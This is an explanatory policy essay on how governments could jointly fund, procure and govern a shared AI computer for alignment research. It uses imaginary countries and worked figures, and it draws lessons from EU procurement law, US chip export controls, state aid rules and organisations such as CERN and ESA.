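Many foundations avoid the paperwork by giving to an American public charity that makes grants abroad. The charity has to control the money and choose the final recipient itself. If it merely forwards a donation, the tax authority can treat the foundation as having paid the foreign organisation directly. Using a charity also adds a fee and another contract, and the charity may have no money of its own to continue the grant if the foundation withdraws.

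### Who bears the loss when a government stops paying

Suppose Belmark pays its €240 million share of the computer it planned with Arvia in six yearly instalments of €40 million. If its parliament refuses to fund the third and later instalments, Arvia may have to cover the remaining €160 million.

An advance payment would fully protect Arvia if Belmark's parliament later changed its mind, because Belmark's whole contribution would already have arrived. But Belmark would then have little leverage if the machine opened late or worked badly. Belmark should also get a discount for paying early, since at an interest rate of 4 per cent, six annual payments of €40 million, each made at the end of the year, are worth about €210 million on the first day. Belmark may not be allowed to pay in advance, however. British Treasury rules discourage paying before the money is needed, and American law generally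 bars agencies from paying for goods and services before they receive them, unless another law makes an exception.

An independent trustee could hold the €210 million and release part of it each year if the computer works as promised. Belmark's parliament could not then withhold the money from Arvia, and Belmark would lose less if the machine failed. This needs much less money than a permanent endowment, which would have to hold €1 billion to earn €40 million a year at the same rate. An endowment makes more sense for a small grant programme that both countries expect to want for decades. Bad investments would shrink either fund, so the governments need to agree in advance whether they will make up the loss.

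Funding grants through an intermediary charity changes who has promised the money, but the charity can still run short if a government withdraws. Suppose a charity awards ten three-year grants of £1 million each and relies on yearly payments from a government, which stops paying after the first year. The charity needs another £6.7 million to finish all ten. With £2 million in reserve, it can finish three, and the other seven teams lose two thirds of their money. If the charity has guaranteed the grants, it may go bankrupt instead.

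Parallel payment, in which each government pays its own side, protects the other governments' budgets best if one withdraws. If Belmark leaves, Arvia owes Belmark's researchers nothing, but Arvia's own researchers may be left with half a project. The countries also can't easily divide the work on a single machine this way, so parallel payment suits a programme of many small grants better than a computer.

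The safest rule for a research fund is to promise only money it already has. If three governments plan to give £9 million a year between them for three years, the fund could award 27 grants of £1 million at once and pay each in three instalments. If all the governments left after a year, every project would stop with a third of its money. If the fund instead awarded nine fully funded grants each year and the governments left after the first, nine projects would finish and the other eighteen would never start. Funding grants in full would make the fund start more slowly and some good teams wait, but no researcher would hire staff for three years relying on a budget that a parliament had approved for one.

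## Procurement, subsidy, export and security rules

Governments with the money for a joint computer and permission to spend it still need a lawful way to buy it and to let one another's researchers use it. Suppose Cormont, a third imaginary country, joins Arvia and Belmark in buying their 10,000 accelerators. Arvia, which has the hall, is in the EU and so is Belmark, but Cormont isn't. Of the €600 million cost, Arvia now pays €300 million, Belmark €200 million and Cormont €100 million. Before inviting bids, they have to settle whose law governs the tender.

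### One tender under several legal systems

Arvia and Belmark, the two EU members, could award contracts jointly under Article 39 of *Directive 2014/24/EU*. They would agree who does what and which country's procurement law applies, and would state both in the tender documents. Belmark could also buy under Arvian law through an Arvian central purchasing body, an agency that buys on behalf of others. Or the two could set up a joint body and choose between the law of the country where it has its registered office and the law of the country where it operates.

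The choice affects where a losing bidder can complain, because each EU country has its own review body or court for public contracts. In a 2023 case about a purchase that an Austrian purchasing body had run for a Bulgarian electricity company, the EU's Court of Justice held that the law of the purchasing body's country governed complaints as well as the tender. If Belmark bought through Arvia's agency, a Belmarkian company would probably have to complain in Arvia, under Arvian law, about a purchase that its own government had partly paid for.

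Article 39 also forbids authorities from using joint purchases to avoid binding public-law rules that apply to them at home. If Belmark's law required a security review of every large government computer, its ministry couldn't escape the review by choosing Arvian law. Lebon (2022) thinks EU law is far from thorough on the problems that cross-border joint purchases raise. She thinks the most convenient legal structure is a European grouping of territorial cooperation, a joint body that public authorities in several member states can create, though it raises legal questions of its own.

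Few authorities have used these options, according to the law firm CMS's *The Benefits of Joint Cross-Border Public Procurement*, even though a feasibility study of four such projects, published by the European Commission in 2017, had positive results. Procurement law allows Arvia and Belmark to buy together, but it adds legal work and probably some months of delay. Most of that extra work and delay is worthwhile, because open tenders and a right to complain make it harder for a ministry to favour a friendly supplier.

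Cormont has a bigger problem because Article 39 covers only authorities in member states. Scotland had a version of the article while the United Kingdom was in the EU, but *Rules Implementing the Public Contracts Directive* (2021) lists the provision as omitted by the end of that year. Cormont could sign a linked contract with the company that wins the EU tender, but its own procurement law may not let it rely on a competition that another country ran. If Cormont held its own tender, a different company could win.

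A treaty would solve this. EU procurement law exempts contracts that a member state must award under an international agreement with non-member countries, if the purchase is for a project the signatories will carry out or use together. The three governments could then write one tender procedure and name one court or arbitration panel for complaints. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty could easily take longer than the tender, so a treaty makes most sense if the three expect to buy several generations of machines.

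EuroHPC already offers an alternative. Article 168 of the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how EU bodies spend money, lets those bodies buy jointly with national authorities. The gigafactory tender uses this article, and the EU's own procurement rules govern the whole purchase, so the eighteen signatory states didn't have to choose among their national laws. A losing bidder normally has two months to take EuroHPC to the EU's General Court, as Lenovo did over an earlier supercomputer. Article 168 also lets candidates for EU membership and members of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway, take part if a treaty specifically provides for it. If Cormont were a more distant country, it would probably have to buy separately.

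The rules for national buyers may change. The European Commission (2025) has evaluated the procurement directives, as it usually does before proposing new law. An authority that starts a joint tender now still has to plan around Article 39, because even a quick reform would take years to pass through the EU's institutions and take effect nationally.

These rules matter much less to a joint fund for alignment research. Procurement law covers purchases, and a grant generally isn't a purchase if the researchers own their results and can publish them.

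### Which suppliers may compete

Once the three have settled on a procedure, they must decide which companies may bid. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement binds 49 of its members, including the EU countries, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Each party must treat suppliers from the other parties no worse than its own when it makes purchases that it has agreed to cover and that exceed certain values. For these purchases, it must also publish its tenders and give suppliers a way to challenge the result. Article 25 of the EU directive, on EUR-Lex, deals with the agreement's effect on purchases inside the EU.

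If Cormont has joined the agreement, server makers from Arvia and Cormont can normally compete in each other's countries on equal terms. This has little downside for the buyers and usually brings them more bids. The agreement becomes an obstacle only if the governments want to reserve the work for companies from the three countries. It exempts purchases that are indispensable for national security or defence, and purchases made under an international agreement for a joint project by the signatories. The treaty that would set up a single tender procedure for the three countries could therefore also let them limit who bids.

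EuroHPC JU states in the gigafactory tender that the WTO agreement doesn't apply, and restricts participation to protect the EU's digital infrastructure and supply chains. It still admits companies from all OECD countries, partly because the EU market may not supply everything a gigafactory needs, but adds that this sets no precedent for later tenders. The EU can therefore exclude suppliers it doesn't trust and keep the American suppliers it can't replace, but other governments can use the same argument against European companies.

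Some countries also favour domestic goods by law. Under the US Buy American Act of 1933, civilian agencies add 20 per cent to the price of a foreign product when they compare it with a domestic one, or 30 per cent if the lowest domestic offer comes from a small business. A $100 million foreign offer would lose to a domestic offer of $119 million. To count as domestic, a product must generally be made in the United States, and US components must make up at least 65 per cent of its total component cost (75 per cent from 2029).

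The Buy American Act would interfere with a joint computer less than its reputation suggests. Commercially available information technology is exempt, and the Act applies to goods, so a contract for access time largely avoids it. The United States also waives the preference for domestic goods on larger purchases from countries in the WTO procurement agreement, including Taiwan, where most advanced accelerators come from. In return, American agencies generally can't buy from countries that have no such agreement, so a server assembled in Malaysia could be harder to sell to them than a more expensive one from Mexico. Supporters of preferences want to keep factories and skills at home in case imports stop. That is a serious argument for chips, but a joint buyer that pays 20 per cent more for them can buy fewer with the same budget.

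On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that includes a preference margin in public procurement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a Regulation establishing a framework of measures* (2026). The act would also sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance, as Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* explains. Level 1 requires infrastructure in the EU, and level 2 requires the provider to demonstrate independence from non-EU countries. Level 3 adds criteria for EU ownership, control and staff, and level 4 requires full transparency and control of the supply chain.

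Member states would assess the risks of their critical public services and choose the level for each, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. If Arvia required level 2 for its health researchers and Belmark required level 3 for the same work, a joint tender would have to meet the stricter requirement or split into two parts. A computer in Cormont wouldn't reach even level 1, however closely Cormont cooperated with the EU.

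The proposal needs agreement from both the Parliament and the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), so legislators can still change it. The Belgian law firm Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) says the proposal would complicate procurement rules that are already becoming fragmented. The Commission's motive is reasonable, since a hospital or tax office that depends on one foreign provider is exposed to that provider's government. For joint purchases, the most useful amendment would treat facilities in named partner countries as if they were in the EU, at least for work that isn't sensitive.

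### When buying becomes a subsidy

EU countries generally may not give a company state aid, meaning an advantage that distorts competition within the EU, unless the Commission approves it or an exemption applies. A government that buys computing time it needs at the market price gives the operator no advantage. If it pays too much or buys hours nobody will use, it may be subsidising the operator.

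In the 1990s the Spanish province of Vizcaya agreed to buy tens of thousands of travel vouchers from a ferry company, without basing the number on its actual needs. The EU's Court of First Instance ruled in 1999 that a purchase can still be state aid even if the authority gets something in return. Buying time on a shared computing facility is quite similar, since a government may commit years before it knows how many hours its researchers want, and partly because it would like the facility to exist.

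An open tender is the usual evidence that a price is fair. It is weaker evidence when only one or two companies bid, which could happen in the gigafactory scheme because each facility needs a large investment. Bids are judged on technical quality and expected impact as well as price, so the lowest bid may not win.

Section 4 of EuroHPC JU's tender covers states that want to pay more than the EU. In the earlier example of a large gigafactory in Arvia, the EU paid €200 million, Arvia €120 million and Belmark €80 million. If Arvia raised its offer to €170 million, the two states would exceed the EU's contribution by €50 million. They could agree to reduce their payments to €200 million in total. Or they could still contribute the extra €50 million to get more hours, but that €50 million would have to comply with the state aid rules.

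At the example's price of €1.37 per chip-hour, the extra €50 million buys about 36 million hours. If private customers paid €1.20 for the same service, Arvia would be overpaying by about €6 million. If its researchers also had no use for most of the hours, the Commission could treat much more of the €50 million as aid. State aid law covers money that member states control, so it doesn't apply to the EU's own €200 million, which an EU body controls. The tender gives no reason why the states' matching €200 million needs no similar check, so a cautious ministry would document its researchers' needs and market prices for that money too.

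State aid law bars a government from paying aid that needs approval until the Commission has approved it. The Commission has two months for a first review once it has all the information, and a full investigation can last over a year. If a government pays too early, the Commission has up to ten years to order it to recover the aid with interest. The rules are worth keeping, because without them countries that wanted a gigafactory could bid against each other with public money, and the richest would usually win. An open tender based on a record of real demand avoids most of the delay.

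Aid can also reach the users. Arvia can usually give its hours free to a university for ordinary research, but free hours give a company an advantage. Under the exemption for small amounts, a country can give one company up to €300,000 over three years without asking the Commission. At €1.37 an hour, that is about 219,000 chip-hours, enough to run 25 chips for a year. This would help a start-up adapt an existing model but wouldn't be enough to train a large one.

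Cormont isn't subject to EU state aid law, but its money can still delay a tender in the EU. Gigafactory bidders must notify all financial contributions of at least €4 million per non-EU country that they received in the previous three years. They must list smaller contributions in a declaration, except those from countries that gave less than €300,000 in total. Main subcontractors and suppliers must report too. The EU regulation on foreign subsidies counts government purchases as contributions, so if Cormont paid an operator €100 million for access time, the operator would have to report it when it next bid. The Commission normally has 20 working days for a first review, or 110 in total if it investigates in depth, and the buyer can't award the contract to that bidder during the review. Receiving such money doesn't bar an operator from bidding, and bidders can shorten the delay by collecting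 the figures before the tender opens.

### American licences for chips and remote use

Most advanced accelerators contain or depend on American technology, so American export law still applies to them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues the export licences. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send such chips to nearly any country except 18 allies. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) lists the 18. Only ten were EU members, so the rule would have treated some of the EU states that buy through EuroHPC differently from others.

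Chip companies including Nvidia objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule and would publish a replacement later, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the old rule, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. American licences now depend on which country receives the chips, who owns the company they are for, and who uses them remotely.

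Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight also describe a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates that exempts transactions involving only preapproved organisations. BIS can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

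Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. This requirement dates from November 2023. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure whether it still applied, but BIS confirmed in 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

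Under a new rule on remote use, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, companies from these restricted countries with compute above a threshold. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up over all the chips involved. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or 7.5 per cent of the three countries' 10,000 accelerators and less than 1 per cent of a full-size large gigafactory.

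If Arvia isn't one of the listed countries, the chips can go there without a licence, and researchers from Arvia, Belmark and Cormont can all use them. What matters is which companies use the machine and who owns them:

| Users of the computer in Arvia | Does the remote-use rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| Universities and local companies from the three countries | No, unless they work for a restricted company |
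| A Belmarkian subsidiary of a Chinese company, using 500 H100-equivalents | No, it is below the threshold |
| That subsidiary, plus another restricted company using 300 | Probably yes, because they use 800 together |
| The same two companies at separate sites that work as one system | Probably yes, because linked sites count together |
| A Cormontian company using 1,000 to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes |
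| A Chinese-owned online shop using 1,000 only to recommend products | No, but the supplier must report it to BIS |

How the rules treat linked sites matters for Europe because EuroHPC is connecting national machines and some gigafactory bids combine sites in several countries. If the sites share work as a single system, restricted companies' use across all of them could count towards one threshold, and no single operator might know the total. The partners would need a common register of users and owners.

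A later change of users can also require a licence. If Belmark sold some unused hours to a Chinese-owned company three years after the machine opened, and this raised restricted use above the threshold, the operator would need American authorisation for chips already installed, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

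Arvia would also have to give its supplier information about its customers. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information. Suppliers might therefore refuse to ship chips to a public operator that had promised its users confidentiality. Katten also stresses that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips. For Arvia, the rule mainly adds paperwork, provided the agreement between the three limits how much restricted companies may use.

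Suppose Cormont is Brazil or Singapore and wants the machine in its own territory. The supplier needs a licence regardless of who will use the machine. A recipient headquartered in the United States is exempt if the supplier reports each month, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company could build a data centre in Cormont without a licence, while Cormont's research ministry would need one for the same chips. Cormont's easiest solution is to leave the hardware in Arvia and take its share as access time. If it insists on its own machine, it could ask Washington for an exception for preapproved buyers, like the one the United Arab Emirates has.

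BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the CCP, argues in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that Chinese companies have exploited this gap for years. The rule's logic is sound, because a company that can rent a thousand chips over the internet gets most of the benefit of owning them. The threshold is more open to criticism. WilmerHale calls it notably low and points out that even the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order.

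WilmerHale also doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American policy on these chips has changed three times in under two years, and Arvia and its partners expect their computer to last six years. Their supply contract should specify who pays if BIS issues a licence late or refuses it.

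### Checking users and research partners

Each government will also want to check the people and organisations that use the machine. These checks only partly overlap. Britain requires many foreign researchers to get clearance before they work on sensitive technology, but exempts citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allies. Since 2024, Canada's federal research councils have refused grants in sensitive fields, including some AI research, if anyone involved in the funded work is affiliated with an organisation on a government list. Most of the listed organisations are Chinese, Russian or Iranian.

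A team with one such affiliation could therefore be acceptable to a British funder but ineligible for Canadian money. If the project relied on both, it would have to drop the affiliated researcher or lose half its budget. The checks block a few collaborations and delay many more. They serve a purpose because methods for finding weaknesses in AI models can also help people exploit them. But alignment research benefits from contact with Chinese scientists, whose country's developers will face the same technical problems.

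Partners could agree to accept one another's checks, much as funders accept one another's reviews under a lead agency arrangement. They would need a common list of organisations and a rule for cases where they disagree. It would also help to base each project's checks on what its members will be able to see, since a mathematician who works only from published papers needs much less scrutiny than someone who handles an unreleased model.

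### Data that foreign courts can reach

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a provider within their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. Under EU data protection law, a foreign court order isn't enough by itself to justify a transfer of personal data unless an international agreement supports it. A US court could therefore order an American company that runs a machine in Arvia to hand over personal data that EU law prohibits it from transferring.

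The gigafactory tender includes conditions meant to prevent this. EuroHPC JU requires operational data, including logs and metadata, to stay in the EU and under a member state's jurisdiction. Staff of the host or the coordinator must carry out critical work, such as system administration and disaster recovery, inside the EU. These conditions apply in addition to the limits on who may own the coordinator. They raise operating costs because an operator can't send night-time maintenance to cheaper staff in another time zone.

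These conditions may not cover the capacity that large American cloud companies rent, so if a Belmarkian hospital bought computing from one of these tenants, an American court might still be able to reach its data even though the facility is in the EU. The hospital should therefore ask who controls the service.

The United Kingdom and Australia have agreements with the United States on direct requests for electronic evidence in serious criminal cases. A similar agreement with the EU would settle many of the conflicts between EU and American law, but American investigators could still obtain the data. Courts need access to evidence held abroad, or criminals could avoid them by choosing a foreign server. For the few datasets that no foreign government should see, an operator with no American parent or management is safer.

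### Protecting model weights

A shared computer may also hold unpublished model weights, which can be more valuable than its users' data. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export such weights for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The November 2026 rule removed that control, as Holland & Knight note. American developers therefore no longer face this requirement when giving a British or Belmarkian institute a copy of a model, which removes one obstacle to joint safety research. But the control also gave developers a legal reason to protect the weights, and the partners now have to rely mostly on contracts, their own security and whatever other export and secrecy laws apply.

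Model weights are easy to copy once someone has access to them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic from the part of the machine that held the weights to 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, and staff would have a much better chance of noticing it. The limit would inconvenience researchers who needed to send out large results, but many tests of a model's behaviour produce only text and measurements.

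The partners can also run researchers' programs where the weights are stored instead of sending out copies. A team in Cormont would submit an experiment, the computer in Arvia would run it on the model, and the team would receive the results after a check. Three governments can then study one model without securing three copies. However, this arrangement delays the work, and a developer could still refuse experiments that might embarrass it unless the contract prevented that.

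EuroHPC's tender provides for extra security when sensitive research has both military and civilian uses, but it doesn't require gigafactories to handle formally classified information. If the three governments wanted to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and their intelligence services classified the test material, they would need an accredited site, cleared staff and an agreement on sharing classified information. Many allies already have such agreements. Most of Belmark's university researchers would be unable to take part, so the governments should keep the classified tests separate and do the rest of the alignment work on the shared machine.

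## Permanent joint research organisations: CERN, ESA and ITER

Arvia, Belmark and Cormont, the three imaginary countries that want to share a computer, will need to replace it after about six years. If they have only a purchase agreement, they will have to negotiate again about the site, the law and each country's share. A permanent organisation would let them settle most of this once. European governments have run such organisations for particle physics since 1954 (CERN) and for space since 1975 (the European Space Agency, or ESA). Seven partners, including the EU, the United States and China, are building an experimental fusion reactor, ITER, in southern France through a similar organisation.

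### What a permanent organisation adds

An organisation with legal personality can own property, hire staff and sign contracts in its own name. In the original plan for two countries, Arvia's ministry signed the supply contract and then had to collect Belmark's share. A joint organisation would sign instead, and neither ministry would owe the supplier directly. A member could still fail to pay, but the others would share the loss. CERN's members waived Ukraine's contribution for 2025 and covered the CHF 1.03 million in proportion to their own shares, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Germany contributes more than 200 times as much as Ukraine, so a German default would be much harder for the other members to cover.

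Membership continues until a state withdraws. A country that gives notice to leave CERN stays a member until the end of the following financial year, which gives the others some time to adjust. The ITER agreement is stricter: no partner could leave in the first ten years, and one that leaves later still owes its share of the construction cost. Parliaments still vote on the money each year, but a treaty obligation is harder to cut than a project grant.

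CERN can also move money between years, which many ministries can't. In 2025 it received CHF 1,438 million and spent CHF 1,398 million, partly because several projects ran late. It moved about CHF 84 million of planned spending on materials to later years. At the end of 2025 it still had a cumulative deficit of CHF 220 million, so it had in effect spent some of its members' future contributions early.

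Organisations founded by treaty usually write their own procurement rules and pay no VAT. A VAT exemption would stop Belmark from losing a sixth of its computing budget to tax. Staff of these organisations also normally pay no national income tax on their salaries. CERN taxes its staff itself, and the CHF 38 million it collected in 2025 appears in its accounts as both revenue and expense. The drawback of these privileges is weaker outside control. National courts generally can't hear a losing bidder's complaint against such an organisation, so the bidder has to rely on whatever procedure the organisation offers.

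Permanent organisations also have continuing costs, such as staff pensions. CERN paid CHF 60 million into its pension fund in 2025, about 4 per cent of its revenue. Three countries that expect to buy one computer have no reason to take on pensions, but the cost is easier to justify if they will be buying computers for thirty years.

### Four legal forms

Governments can create a joint body by treaty, but this is usually the slowest way. They can also use one of two legal forms that the EU offers, or become shareholders in an ordinary company.

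| Form | Who creates it | Main advantage | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Governments sign a treaty and ratify it | Own procurement and tax rules, open to any country | Takes years to negotiate and is hard to amend | CERN, ESA, ITER |
| EU joint undertaking | The Council of the European Union, by regulation | Direct access to the EU budget | Depends on EU programmes and seven-year budgets | EuroHPC |
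| European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) | The European Commission, when countries apply | No VAT on most purchases, own procurement rules | Brings no EU money by itself | European Spallation Source, a neutron source in Sweden |
| National company with foreign shareholders | The shareholders, under the host country's law | Quick to set up, familiar to banks and suppliers | The host's tax and company law apply | European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg |

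An ERIC needs at least one EU member state and two other countries that are either EU members or associated with the EU's research programmes. Arvia and Belmark could therefore found one with Cormont only if Cormont was associated. Otherwise they would need another partner that qualified.

A company is the easiest form to start with, but it can be awkward if the shareholders fall out. Russia was the second-largest shareholder in European XFEL when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The company suspended its cooperation with Russian institutions, but removing a shareholder is harder than removing a research partner. A shareholders' agreement should therefore set out what happens to the votes, shares and unpaid contributions of a country that the others no longer want to work with.

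### What counts as success

When governments say that a joint organisation worked, they mostly mean that its members paid what they promised, it delivered the facility at roughly the promised time and cost, researchers used the results, and the members stayed. These criteria are worth assessing separately because a project can collect money for years without delivering anything, and a facility can open on time but attract few users. None of them measures value for money, since an organisation could meet all four and still achieve less than its members would have achieved by spending the same money at home.

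### How CERN shares its costs

CERN's convention ties each country's share of the budget to its national income. Members contribute a total of CHF 1,232 million for 2026, and the five largest contributors provide 65 per cent of it. The table shows their shares for 2010 and those CERN lists for 2026. It also includes Switzerland, whose share has grown a good deal.

| Country | Share in 2010 | Share in 2026 | Contribution in 2026 |
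|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.3% | 20.4% | CHF 252 million |
| United Kingdom | 14.6% | 15.1% | CHF 186 million |
| France | 15.6% | 13.0% | CHF 160 million |
| Italy | 11.6% | 9.6% | CHF 119 million |
| Spain | 8.9% | 7.0% | CHF 86 million |
| Switzerland | 2.4% | 3.8% | CHF 47 million |

With a formula like this, members don't have to bargain over shares every year. France's share fell by more than two and a half percentage points, and Italy's and Spain's by about two each, without any government having to ask for a reduction. The shares fell mostly because other members' incomes grew faster. A little of the change came from the five countries that joined between 2010 and 2026, which now pay 4.5 per cent of the total. The 20 countries that were already members have all stayed, and together they pay only about 6 per cent more in Swiss francs than they did in 2010.

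Large contributors have more weight in some decisions. For example, CERN's finance committee can approve the annual report only if a majority of the members voting agree and those in favour provide at least 51 per cent of all contributions. Germany, the United Kingdom and France together pay 48.5 per cent, so they can't block approval without at least one other member.

Steady membership fees don't pay for everything. CERN's members want to build a larger collider, and CERN has estimated its cost at about CHF 15 billion, or twelve years of contributions at the present level. In May 2026 the members asked CERN's management to seek political support and funding, and they aim to decide on the collider by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

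Money from outside the treaty is also less secure. The United States isn't a member of CERN but supports its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The Trump administration proposed cutting this support from $20.5 million in 2024 to $12 million in 2026, according to Science|Business' *Trump budget cuts hit CERN and other global science partnerships*. To save a similar amount, a member would have had to persuade the other members or leave.

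### How CERN steers its contracts

CERN tries to spread its orders among the countries that pay for it. It calculates each member's return coefficient, which is the country's share of the value of supply contracts divided by its share of the budget. A country that pays 10 per cent of the budget and wins 8 per cent of the contracts by value has a coefficient of 0.8. CERN calls a country "poorly balanced" if its coefficient is below 1.

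CERN's *Selection and adjudication criteria for supply contracts* (2025) lets some firms offering goods from poorly balanced countries win contracts above CHF 100,000 by matching a lower bid from a well-balanced country. Suppose a French firm offers to make a set of magnets for CHF 1 million, a British firm for 1.15 million, a Norwegian firm for 1.19 million and a German firm for 1.25 million. France is well balanced and the other three countries aren't. CERN negotiates with the two lowest bidders from poorly balanced countries whose offers are within 20 per cent of the French one, which includes the British and Norwegian firms but not the German one. If the British firm agrees to match the French price, it gets the contract. If it refuses, the contract goes to the Norwegian firm, provided that firm agrees to the same price.

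Under the rule, CERN pays CHF 1 million whichever firm wins, but the French firm may lose despite making the best offer, which gives it less reason to prepare a careful bid next time. In slides for its finance committee, CERN (2024) acknowledged that its procedures for raising national returns create extra work, take a long time and reduce competition. CERN also has a stronger tool, limited tendering, which allows only firms from the twelve countries with the lowest returns to bid, but it has used this less than it expected to.

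CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 18 of the 25 full members as poorly balanced on supply contracts for the year to February 2027, including Germany and the United Kingdom, the two largest payers. France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland are well balanced. Perfect balance is nearly impossible because the coefficients compare shares of a fixed total, so if some members win more than their share, others must win less.

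Bastianin and Del Bo (2019) studied companies that had registered as potential suppliers to the LHC and found that their technology strongly affected whether they received an order, and that the national-return rules also had an effect. Balancing suppliers' abilities against national return is probably sensible. Return rules help governments defend their contributions at home, but an organisation can't create a magnet industry in a country that has none.

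### What CERN's suppliers gained

Governments often justify CERN by its benefits to industry. Most of the early evidence came from surveys, in which managers may remember the benefits as larger than they were. *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures* (Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues) used company accounts instead. Of the 1,296 suppliers that received LHC orders of more than CHF 10,000 between 1995 and 2008, 365 had accounts covering enough years to study. The study compared each firm before and after its first order. Because the firms received their first orders in different years, those that had not yet become suppliers served as a comparison group. The study also controlled for lasting differences between firms and for changes in each country's economy.

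After their first CERN order, firms invested more in intangible assets (which include research), filed more patents and sold more per employee. The yearly change in their operating profit margin was about 0.85 percentage points higher. The increase in profits was clear only for firms with high-tech orders, not for those selling standard products. If CERN's reputation alone had attracted other customers, both groups should have gained. The difference suggests that firms learned something from solving CERN's technical problems.

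The sample leaves out firms that went bankrupt and Swiss firms, which made up 30 per cent of the original suppliers but don't have to publish their accounts. More than half of the firms studied are French. A growing firm may also be more likely to win a CERN order, in which case some of the growth would have happened anyway. Castelnovo and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

*Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues, 2026) dealt with part of this problem by comparing 815 newer suppliers with firms that had never supplied CERN, matched by country, industry, size and type. The suppliers' turnover grew by an additional 14 per cent and their employment by 13 per cent within five years of the first order. Their stock of patents grew by an additional 15 per cent, mostly after about four years. Matching can't remove differences that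 don't appear in accounts, such as a manager's ambition, but two studies with different methods and firms reached similar conclusions.

Neither study shows that countries had to work together to get these benefits. A national laboratory with equally difficult orders might help its suppliers as much. The results also give little support to buying AI compute to benefit industry, because most of the money would go on standard accelerators and servers that suppliers already sell to other customers. The industrial case is stronger for a joint buyer that commissions a new cooling system or adapts software to unfamiliar chips.

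CERN's research is widely used. Its journal articles from 1989 to 2024 received an average of 38.8 citations, compared with 22.4 for the field of nuclear and high-energy physics, according to Rosemberg and colleagues. Thousands of physicists work on the LHC's experiments and cite one another's papers, which probably raises CERN's average. But some of this research can be done only at CERN, so the people who use it could not have got it elsewhere.

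### ESA: contracts that match contributions

ESA applies national return more strictly than CERN does. It has tried to place contracts in each country worth about as much as the country paid in, after deducting its own costs. ESA's convention, published by the FCDO, the British foreign ministry, requires every member to take part in mandatory activities and pay towards common costs. Members also choose which optional programmes to support, such as rockets or Earth observation, and how much to pay for each. Most of ESA's money goes through these programmes.

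Suppose Arvia, Belmark and Cormont pay €100 million for a satellite. If ESA accepted the lowest bid for each part, Arvia's experienced firms would win most of the work.

| Country | Pays | Wins with the lowest bids | Return coefficient | Wins after ESA moves €20 million of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | €50 million | €70 million | 1.4 | €50 million |
| Belmark | €30 million | €25 million | 0.83 | €30.75 million |
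| Cormont | €20 million | €5 million | 0.25 | €22.25 million |

In the last column, ESA moves €20 million of Arvia's work to the other two countries, whose firms charge 15 per cent more. All three coefficients are then close to 1, but the satellite costs €103 million, or 3 per cent more. Arvia may still prefer this to losing a partner. If Cormont left because it got so little work, the programme would have only €80 million. With Cormont and the return rule, €100 million buys work that would have cost about €97 million at the lowest prices. Even if the moved work cost twice what Arvia's firms charge, the €100 million would buy about €83 million worth.

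ESA's geographical return rule, which gives each member state's firms contracts roughly in proportion to its contribution, also has less visible costs. A project with suppliers in many countries needs more coordination, and a government may insist on a factory that duplicates one in a neighbouring country. Europe's Ariane 6 rocket, which firms in 13 countries helped to build, first flew in July 2024, four years later than planned. Critics blame the division of work for some of its problems, though new technology and the pandemic also caused delays. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that ESA abandon the rule. Little public evidence shows how much the rule adds to prices overall, so its critics and defenders rely mainly on individual projects.

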